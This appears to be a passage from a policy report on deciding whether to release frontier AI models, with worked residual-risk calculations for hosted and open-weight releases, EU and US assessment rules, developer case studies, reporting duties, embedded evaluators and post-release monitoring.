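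2. Test the model against those capability thresholds, and deploy it only if it lacks the capabilities or has adequate safeguards.

In their view, a risk threshold is more principled because it concerns the harm itself, but testers can measure a capability more reliably. They suggested developers could set the risk threshold by borrowing from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying people, or looking at the risks people already accept.

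The institute's second draft partly addresses Schuett and colleagues' objection to comparing residual risk with risk tolerance. Developers match expected capabilities to safeguards during planning, but that comparison is still the final step.

They were right that the estimates are imprecise. In the earlier worked example, varying one success rate within its plausible range moved the added risk from 0.04 to 0.76 attacks a year. But a capability threshold also depends on an estimate of risk, because someone has to decide which test score is dangerous. Raman and colleagues similarly note that capability thresholds can contain an unstated risk tolerance. The main advantage of the two-stage method is that the developer makes the uncertain judgement before it has seen the results and before a launch date is close. Outsiders can then check whether the model passed.

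### One model, two releases

A hypothetical AI model shows how the form of release can change the decision. If everyone had the model without safeguards, it would add 0.4 successful attacks a year. Before testing, the developer set its tolerance at 0.15 additional attacks a year and decided to double its estimates as a safety margin.

For a hosted release, let *r* be the risk without safeguards, *b* the share of misuse that the safeguards block, and *t* the chance that a thief steals and publishes the weights within the year. The residual risk is

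(1 − *t*) × *r* × (1 − *b*) + *t* × *r*

If the safeguards block 90% of misuse and the chance of theft is 5%, this comes to 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.058. Doubling that gives 0.116, which is within the tolerance.

If the developer publishes the weights, it cannot rely on any of the safeguards lasting. Its assessment can include some benefit to defenders, who could run the model on their own systems and adapt it. Suppose this prevents 0.1 more attacks a year than defenders could have prevented with a hosted version.

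| Added attacks a year | Hosted, 90% blocked | Hosted, 70% blocked | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| With safeguards | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Residual risk, after theft or better defence | 0.058 | 0.134 | 0.3 |
| Doubled for safety | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.6 |
| Within the tolerance of 0.15? | Yes | No | No |

The open release fails even without the margin of safety. To pass with the margin, better defence would have to prevent at least 0.325 attacks a year, or more than 80% of the attacks the model adds.

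The weaker hosted release has a residual risk of 0.134, just under the tolerance, and fails only because of the margin. A developer that skipped the margin, or chose it after seeing the results, would release the model. With a 5% chance of theft, the hosted release passes only if its safeguards block about 86% of misuse. Refusing 86% of harmful requests would not be enough, because attackers can try again.

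The chance of theft also builds up over time. If it stays at 5% a year, the chance that the weights are public by the end of the second year is 9.75%. The formula then gives a doubled estimate of 0.1502, slightly over the limit, and the estimate rises again in the third year. A release that passes in its first year can therefore fail later without any change to the model or its safeguards. However, the model probably adds less risk as other capable models become available. The host can redo the calculation every year and tighten its safeguards if necessary, whereas a developer that publishes the weights has to judge the risk in later years correctly before release.

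### The European acceptance rules

The EU Code's approach is close to the one Schuett and colleagues recommended. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define tiers for each of the specified systemic risks, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories also outline the safeguards that each tier would require and estimate when they will have a model in the next tier.

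The signatory then decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It has to include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed something, or people get around the safeguards. To allow for what the tests may have missed, the European Commission suggests looking at how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

Like the American institute, the Commission sets no numerical threshold, and each signatory defines its own risk tiers. But the Code's commitment is firmer than the guidance in AI 800-1. A developer using AI 800-1 that cannot manage the risk should "determine whether the deployment should be modified or delayed", so it could conclude that neither is necessary. A signatory to the Code has agreed not to proceed with development, internal use or release until the risk is acceptable. It must also justify its decision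 to the EU's AI Office and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Recalling a model doesn't help once people have downloaded its weights. Signatories must also act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. This condition matters more for an open release, and a company about to publish weights should apply it broadly, since people may use the model for years.

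The hypothetical model would be in the same capability tier whether the developer hosted it or published its weights. If that tier required filters and monitoring, the developer could apply them only to the hosted version.

### Green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues wrote their zones specifically for open weights:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered to cause harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and channels for feedback |
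| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by the developer and by hosting platforms | Restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access to vetted researchers or offering an API |
| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular type of harm | Suspend the release and re-evaluate |

The green zone is harder to reach than it may sound, because people can remove a model's refusals and the developer therefore has to be comfortable with a version that refuses nothing. For a leading model, that probably means showing that the dangerous capabilities are missing or add little to what people can already download.

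In the yellow zone, the developer can use identity checks, filters and limits on access, but only while it controls the model. Staging a release delays when those measures stop working. Unless the risk has fallen by then, the last stage is as dangerous as an immediate release. In the worked example, a few months of API access alone would not change the open release's 0.3. The delay would help if defenders used it to fix the flaws that attackers would have exploited, or if the developer learned something that led it to cancel the open release.

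To place a model in a zone, Tse and colleagues weigh its capabilities, the setting in which people will use it and the people who might misuse it against society's ability to withstand the harm. They call for one overall judgement rather than a separate test for each factor. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a society with good cyber defences and unacceptable in one without. This is reasonable for a hosted service, which a company can offer only in some countries. But published weights reach every country at once, so a developer that relies on its home market's defences may be ignoring the places where the model would do the most damage.

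Tse and colleagues also ask developers to report how uncertain their estimate of residual risk is. The estimate is usually more uncertain for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because it depends on how well the model's trained refusals survive tampering, and tests of that have often been misleading.

### Counting the benefits of openness

The same framework lists many benefits of open weights, in four groups. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims and look for flaws, using the same tools as an attacker. Scientists can study how a model works internally, which often requires the weights. Companies and public bodies can adapt a model to languages and specialised tasks that its developer neglected, and run it without an internet connection. Open weights also spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

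Only some of these benefits depend on letting anyone download the weights. A developer could give the weights to vetted researchers, or let approved organisations download them under contract, as Tse and colleagues suggest for models in the yellow zone. That would preserve much of the value for research and auditing. It would do less for a programmer in a poor country who wants to adapt a model to a local language but is unknown to any vetting committee, and it would do little to reduce the developer's power to choose who benefits. Reaching such people and reducing that power are probably the strongest reasons for a fully open release.

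Most of the benefits cannot be measured in attacks per year. The worked example counted better defence, because it prevents attacks, but could not count competition between companies or scientific progress. AI 800-1 lets a developer take these into account by accepting a higher risk for a more useful model. The European acceptance rules include no such step, and the signatory only has to find the risk acceptable. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh the added risk of openness against its added benefit, and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.

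Weighing benefits is sensible, but a developer that does it after testing can keep finding benefits until the model passes. The developer is also usually the one that gains from the release, while other people bear most of the risk. Setting the risk tolerance before testing, with the expected benefits already included, would limit the first problem but not the second.

### The dispute over a stricter threshold

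Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. More people can alter it, they run it in more varied settings, and the developer has no account checks or filters to reduce the risk.

The developer can use the same tolerance for open and hosted models. In the worked example, the doubled estimate has to stay within 0.15, so the residual risk can be at most 0.075. Hosting with good safeguards leaves 14.5% of the original risk (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05). The developer could therefore host a model whose risk without safeguards is up to about 0.52 (0.075 / 0.145), but could publish the weights only if that risk is at most 0.175 (0.075 + 0.1). With the same tolerance, the limit for open weights is about a third of the limit for hosting.

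The result depends on how much misuse the hosted safeguards block. If they blocked only 50%, hosting would leave 52.5% of the risk, and the limit for a hosted model would fall to 0.14, below the limit for open weights. The two limits are equal when the safeguards block about 60% of misuse. Someone who thinks jailbreaks defeat most hosted safeguards therefore has little reason to support a stricter threshold for open models, at least for misuse that jailbreaking makes possible. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that access controls on closed models can fail, and they think developers might be able to raise the threshold for open models over time if the open-source community proves good at finding threats.

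NTIA started from the evidence a government would need before restricting open weights. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, part of its 2024 report, considers three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose the second and advised against restrictions "at this time". The government would collect and evaluate evidence and act on the results, and it could still restrict certain classes of weights later. Raman and colleagues note that the plan included keeping a set of risk cases and thresholds to guide the monitoring.

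These positions can be reconciled. A government that bans a type of release overrides thousands of people's choices, so it should need good evidence. A developer can withhold its own model on weaker evidence, and it may have alarming test results that no government has seen. Someone could consistently oppose a ban in 2024 and still think that a particular company should not have published a particular model.

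The main disagreement is about what to do while evidence is missing. An unnecessary six-month delay deprives users of six months of benefits, but nobody can reverse a mistaken release. That favours waiting if someone will use the time to run tests. Otherwise, the developer will know no more after six months than it did before. The weakness of NTIA's plan is that by the time monitoring shows a released model is dangerous, the government can act only on later models or on society's defences.

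As a compromise, Schuett and colleagues suggested that developers of highly capable models should consider alternatives to open release, assess the risks more extensively before publishing weights, and not publish a model more capable than every existing one. The last rule is simple to apply, but as closed models improve, it allows the release of ever more powerful open models as long as they stay slightly behind.

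There is much more evidence about cyber capabilities now than when NTIA wrote its report. In 2026, government testers found that open-weight models could complete whole attacks on small simulated networks. There is less evidence about biology and about actual harm. Overall, the evidence seems strong enough to expect a developer with a leading open-weight model to test an altered version before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but it does not justify banning open weights in general.

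### What developers have decided

Anthropic made one of the most cautious recent release decisions in April 2026. Citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The U.S. AI Safety Institute had suggested much the same approach in its list of mitigations: start with a limited audience, work with security professionals to fix flaws, and widen access later.

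Epoch AI's June 2026 review of the public evidence partly supported Anthropic's concern. It found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but left unclear whether the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Restricting access was still a reasonable response, since Anthropic could reverse it if the fears proved exaggerated.

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This follows the logic of residual risk, because Anthropic changed what users could get from a capable model instead of waiting for a less capable one.

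The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reported on 17 July that the US government had abruptly withdrawn the Fable and Mythos models a month earlier. The product line continued, and Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A withdrawal like this is possible only while a company still controls access to the model.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in stages. Citing dual-use risks, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights once its safety evaluations and preparations were complete, according to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company. Unlike a full release on the first day, this gave defenders some warning and Z.AI a chance to change its mind.

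But completing an evaluation is different from passing one. In describing the release, Tse and colleagues do not say which results would have made Z.AI keep the weights private, or which of their own three zones the model was in. The later finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits suggests that the staged release left a considerable risk. Staging a release is a much more useful safeguard when the developer says in advance what would stop it from moving to the next stage.

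Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 left even less room for a change of plan. The company called the model open from the start, subtitling its launch announcement, *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, "Open Frontier Intelligence". When UK AISI and CAISI published their preliminary assessment on 23 July, Moonshot was already planning to publish the weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company kept to that date.

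Kimi K3 was available only as a hosted model for about 11 days, and Moonshot had four days to consider the institutes' finding that the model could attack small company networks. Moonshot may have tested the model thoroughly itself before the launch, but an outside assessment that arrives four days before a public deadline is unlikely to change the decision unless its findings are dramatic.

Moonshot also had commercial reasons to publish the weights. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. With the weights public, other companies could run the model on their own machines, which Krywko suggested would spread Kimi K3 well beyond Moonshot's infrastructure and help it compete with closed American models. A delay would have been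 expensive for the company, which is a good reason to settle the conditions for release before announcing a date.

The rule proposed by Schuett and colleagues would have allowed Moonshot to publish Kimi K3, because the best American models were clearly better at hacking. Tse and colleagues' zones would have required Moonshot to show that the risk was broadly acceptable even after someone had altered the model. The joint assessment makes that difficult to argue for cyber-attacks, though Kimi K3 added less risk because other open-weight models were already available.

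### American policy after Kimi K3

American companies are also considering open release. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI developer in San Francisco, published *A Safe Path to Open Weights* the same month Moonshot released Kimi K3.

The Trump administration had favoured open models. Its *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to developers and said the government should create a supportive environment for open models. This went further than NTIA, which had also wanted to encourage innovation but put more emphasis on monitoring.

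Kimi K3 complicated that position. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source* (Feng, 2026) described an argument in Silicon Valley about whether to ban Chinese open models, while their growing use abroad was causing concern in Washington.

Such a ban would differ from the restriction NTIA had considered, because the United States can regulate what American developers publish but has no direct control over a company in Beijing. It could forbid American businesses from using Kimi K3 or American sites from hosting it. That might address worries about dependence on Chinese technology, and taking the model off popular sites would make it somewhat harder for casual misusers to find. But a ban would do little about criminals who already have the weights or can download them from a site in another country.

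## Recording, checking and updating the assessment

People outside a company can judge a risk assessment only from what the developer wrote down. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore listed records to keep for each of the 20 practices in AI 800-1. A developer that prefers another method should document it in similar detail and explain why it works at least as well.

### Six records to look for

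Six of these records are enough to show an outsider whether a developer did the assessment properly.

| Record | What the institute asks developers to document | What should make a reader suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles | The list, how the developer chose it, and a plan for adding to it | Labels such as "low-skilled" with no budget, time or expertise attached |
| Baseline | The proxy models, and how the new model is likely to differ from them | Models compared under different conditions |
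| Tests and elicitation | Tasks and results for each threat profile, with methods detailed enough to repeat | Scores with no account of prompts or tools |
| Red team | Its goal, expertise, resources, access and time | A claim that experts failed to break the safeguards, with no hours given |
| Residual risk | A risk estimate for each deployment, with the level of access it provides | One estimate for both a hosted service and a download |
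| Grounds for the decision | Why the developer judged the risk to be managed and within its tolerance | A tolerance that first appears alongside the results |

The institute's list includes a red team's time and resources but not the time or money testers spent on elicitation. It also has no separate entry for the other tools in the baseline, such as search engines.

The developer's record of how its past predictions turned out is also useful to outsiders, because a company that has underestimated three models in a row should get less benefit of the doubt on the fourth.

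OpenAI's study of gpt-oss does fairly well on this list. It describes the attacker, names the comparison models and explains how its team altered the weights. It is weaker on the reasons for the decision, because readers cannot tell how much added capability would have been too much.

### What should stay private

The institute wanted developers to publish their test methods and results in as much detail as public safety allows, and to describe safeguards without making them easier to defeat. It suggested that developers might share the most sensitive records only with national security authorities. Detailed biological scenarios are among those records, because a list of the steps in an attack, with notes on where the model helped most, would help an attacker.

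If a developer keeps its test tasks secret and reports that its model failed a "realistic" planning task, an outside virologist cannot check whether the task was realistic, and a mistake there could lead to serious harm. The developer can publish the type of actor, the number of tasks, the scores and the pass mark without revealing the tasks. It can also let a cleared reviewer say publicly whether the tasks suited the threat profile.

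The institute marked one record "for internal use". This record summarizes possible weaknesses in the tests and safeguards, deficiencies in the developer's process, and errors in its earlier disclosures. Staff will probably write more candidly if the summary stays private, and publishing a list of weak safeguards would help attackers. But errors in past disclosures seem safe to publish once the developer has corrected them.

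Companies also withhold information for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Withholding such material protects the company more than the public, so outsiders have more reason to object.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to rely on auditors' verdicts. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify, and nobody can develop standards from judgements whose basis is hidden. Cotra wrote about loss of control, but the argument applies almost as well to biological misuse, where companies also decide on mixed evidence. It is weaker for hacking, where another team can often run a similar test and compare the results.

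### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Signatories to the EU Code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with the risk assessment and the justification for release. They keep the supporting records for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk, including to what extent outside evaluators took part.

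| | EU Code | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the assessment | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The public gets a summary |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Regular updates | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Yearly review of the framework |
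| Maximum penalty | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California allows companies to redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

California's law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyber-attack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model through a company's network would probably not count. The law also excludes risks from information that is already public in similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim this exclusion because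 a rival's open-weight model gives out similar information.

Neither regime exempts open-weight models at this level. The AI Act's exemption for open-source providers doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and under SB 53 making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it. But in practice the incident rules affect open-weight developers less, because the deadlines start only once the developer knows about an incident. An open-weight developer usually depends on someone telling it, whereas a developer that hosts its own model may find the evidence in its logs. California partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents to its Office of Emergency Services.

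### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited people familiar with the talks and reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

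On 15 October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, but it decides what falls into them.

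METR published two results on 5 November on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

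The other document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares a public company report with its private version. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to publish this disagreement, which is the best evidence so far that the arrangement is worth having.

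An outside evaluator can also assess a report's redactions. For its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the passages withheld from readers and considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were sound.

None of this shows how well embedded evaluators would check a misuse assessment. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, whose expertise is more relevant to biological weapons than METR's, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and narrower rights to publish.

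In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. A delay could matter greatly if it lasts past the model's release.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement to having resident bank examiners. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because bank examiners work for a regulator and aren't chosen by the bank, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators. Reuters also reported discussion of a rule against embedding evaluators at two companies at once. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the rule would presumably apply to individual employees. It would reduce the risk of leaks but make it harder for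 anyone to notice if one company tests less thoroughly than the other.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to fund embedded evaluators and protect their independence. Public funding would help, but evaluators would still depend on the companies for access unless a law guaranteed it.

### Checking developers of open-weight models

Published weights make some checks much easier. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has pointed out that reproducing a test may require the weights, EconoTimes reports. Any researcher with enough hardware can rerun an open-weight developer's tests, fine-tune the model and publish the result without asking permission or accepting redactions, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with a Claude model.

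An outside researcher studying an open-weight model usually starts after the release, when a bad result can no longer change the decision to release it. The researcher also cannot tell from the weights what the company knew, which tests it dropped, or whether it set its risk tolerance before seeing the scores. Checking those things requires access to the company's records.

METR's outside review of OpenAI's methodology for gpt-oss covered some of this. METR lists a summary of the review dated October 2025, about 11 weeks after the weights were released. Such a review is especially useful for an open-weight model, because outsiders can then test the model itself and see whether the method missed anything.

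No open-weight developer is publicly known to have embedded evaluators on the terms METR has at Anthropic. The nearest equivalents are the vetted partners that tested GLM-5.3 before Z.AI published its weights and the government institutes that tested Kimi K3 through a hosted version. An open-weight developer could go further at little commercial cost by giving an evaluator the weights and the risk assessment a few weeks early, with the right to publish its findings on release day. The developer would risk less than Anthropic does because it is about to publish the weights anyway, though it may still want to protect its training methods.

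### Monitoring a hosted model

For hosted models, the institute recommended automated detection of misuse, with people checking the most suspicious cases. Both stages are useful because serious misuse is rare. As an invented example, suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which are serious attempts at misuse. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will produce nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, so closing every flagged account would mostly punish innocent customers. Staff who review the flagged conversations can find the nine without reading the other 999,000.

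The institute also asked developers to decide in advance who responds to an incident, plan for unfamiliar kinds of misuse, and consider holding drills. It wanted them to offer bounties for reports of flaws and promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith. Without that promise, someone who finds a serious jailbreak may not report it, because finding it probably broke the terms of service.

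A company can describe its monitoring in detail, but there is no accepted standard for judging whether it is adequate. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published as AI 800-4 in March, maps the problems using workshops and a literature review. Executive Gov reported that the agency considers the field fragmented. The agency's own summary (NIST, 2026) lists open questions, including how often to monitor, whether to base monitoring on the level of risk, how monitoring relates to auditing, and how to combine automated and human checks.

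### Monitoring after the weights are public

An open-weight developer has to rely on other people's observations. The institute suggested asking distribution channels to watch for misuse and share what they find. A platform such as Hugging Face can see who uploads an altered model, how they describe it and how often people download it, but not what people ask the model when they run it on their own computers.

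Tracing derived models can show how far a problem has spread. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from and links the versions. If an uploader leaves this out, a researcher can often identify the original model by comparing weights, since light fine-tuning changes most of them only slightly. This helps a platform find public copies of a dangerous version, but not copies that people share privately.

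Investigators may also struggle to trace a harm to a model. Tse and colleagues note that a hosted service can add watermarks or other labels to its output, but someone running open weights can omit or remove them. The victim of a phishing email may therefore not know which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it.

This makes a lack of incident reports weak evidence of safety. If a model were misused in 20 serious incidents a year, and the developer had a 2% chance of hearing about each one, it would hear of none in about two years out of three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The institute recommended standard report formats and shared incident databases, which could both raise that chance. Reports would also be more useful if they named the exact model version, when known.

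### When to reassess

Signatories to the EU Code have to update their assessment when they have reasonable grounds to think that their justification for release no longer holds. The changes most likely to undermine it are these:

| Change | Why the old assessment may be wrong | Who is likely to notice, for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | Better software around the model can make it more capable | People who build or study the tools |
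| New training | Fine-tuning can add skills or remove refusals | The developer for its own versions; platforms and researchers for others |
| New form of release | Customers may gain access that bypasses the tested safeguards | The developer, because it makes the change |
| Evidence of misuse | Attackers may have got further than the testers did | Victims, police and security companies |

New tools are easy to miss because the model itself stays the same. Solaiman warned that a weaker model with better software around it can outperform a stronger one, and that testing the model alone would not reveal this. A developer should therefore repeat some tests on a schedule, even if nothing obvious has happened. The EU's six-month update serves this purpose. A signatory can skip it if the model's capabilities and the ways people can use it have not changed, but someone has to check that first.

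If the new assessment finds too much risk, the host of a closed model can return to an earlier version, switch off a risky feature, limit access to known customers or withdraw the model. These measures work because every request passes through machines that the host or its partners control. A downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot refuse requests.

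The developer can still use the finding to warn likely victims, ask platforms to remove the worst versions, and hold back its next model. It should decide before release who will contact the hosting platforms and which security agencies to warn.
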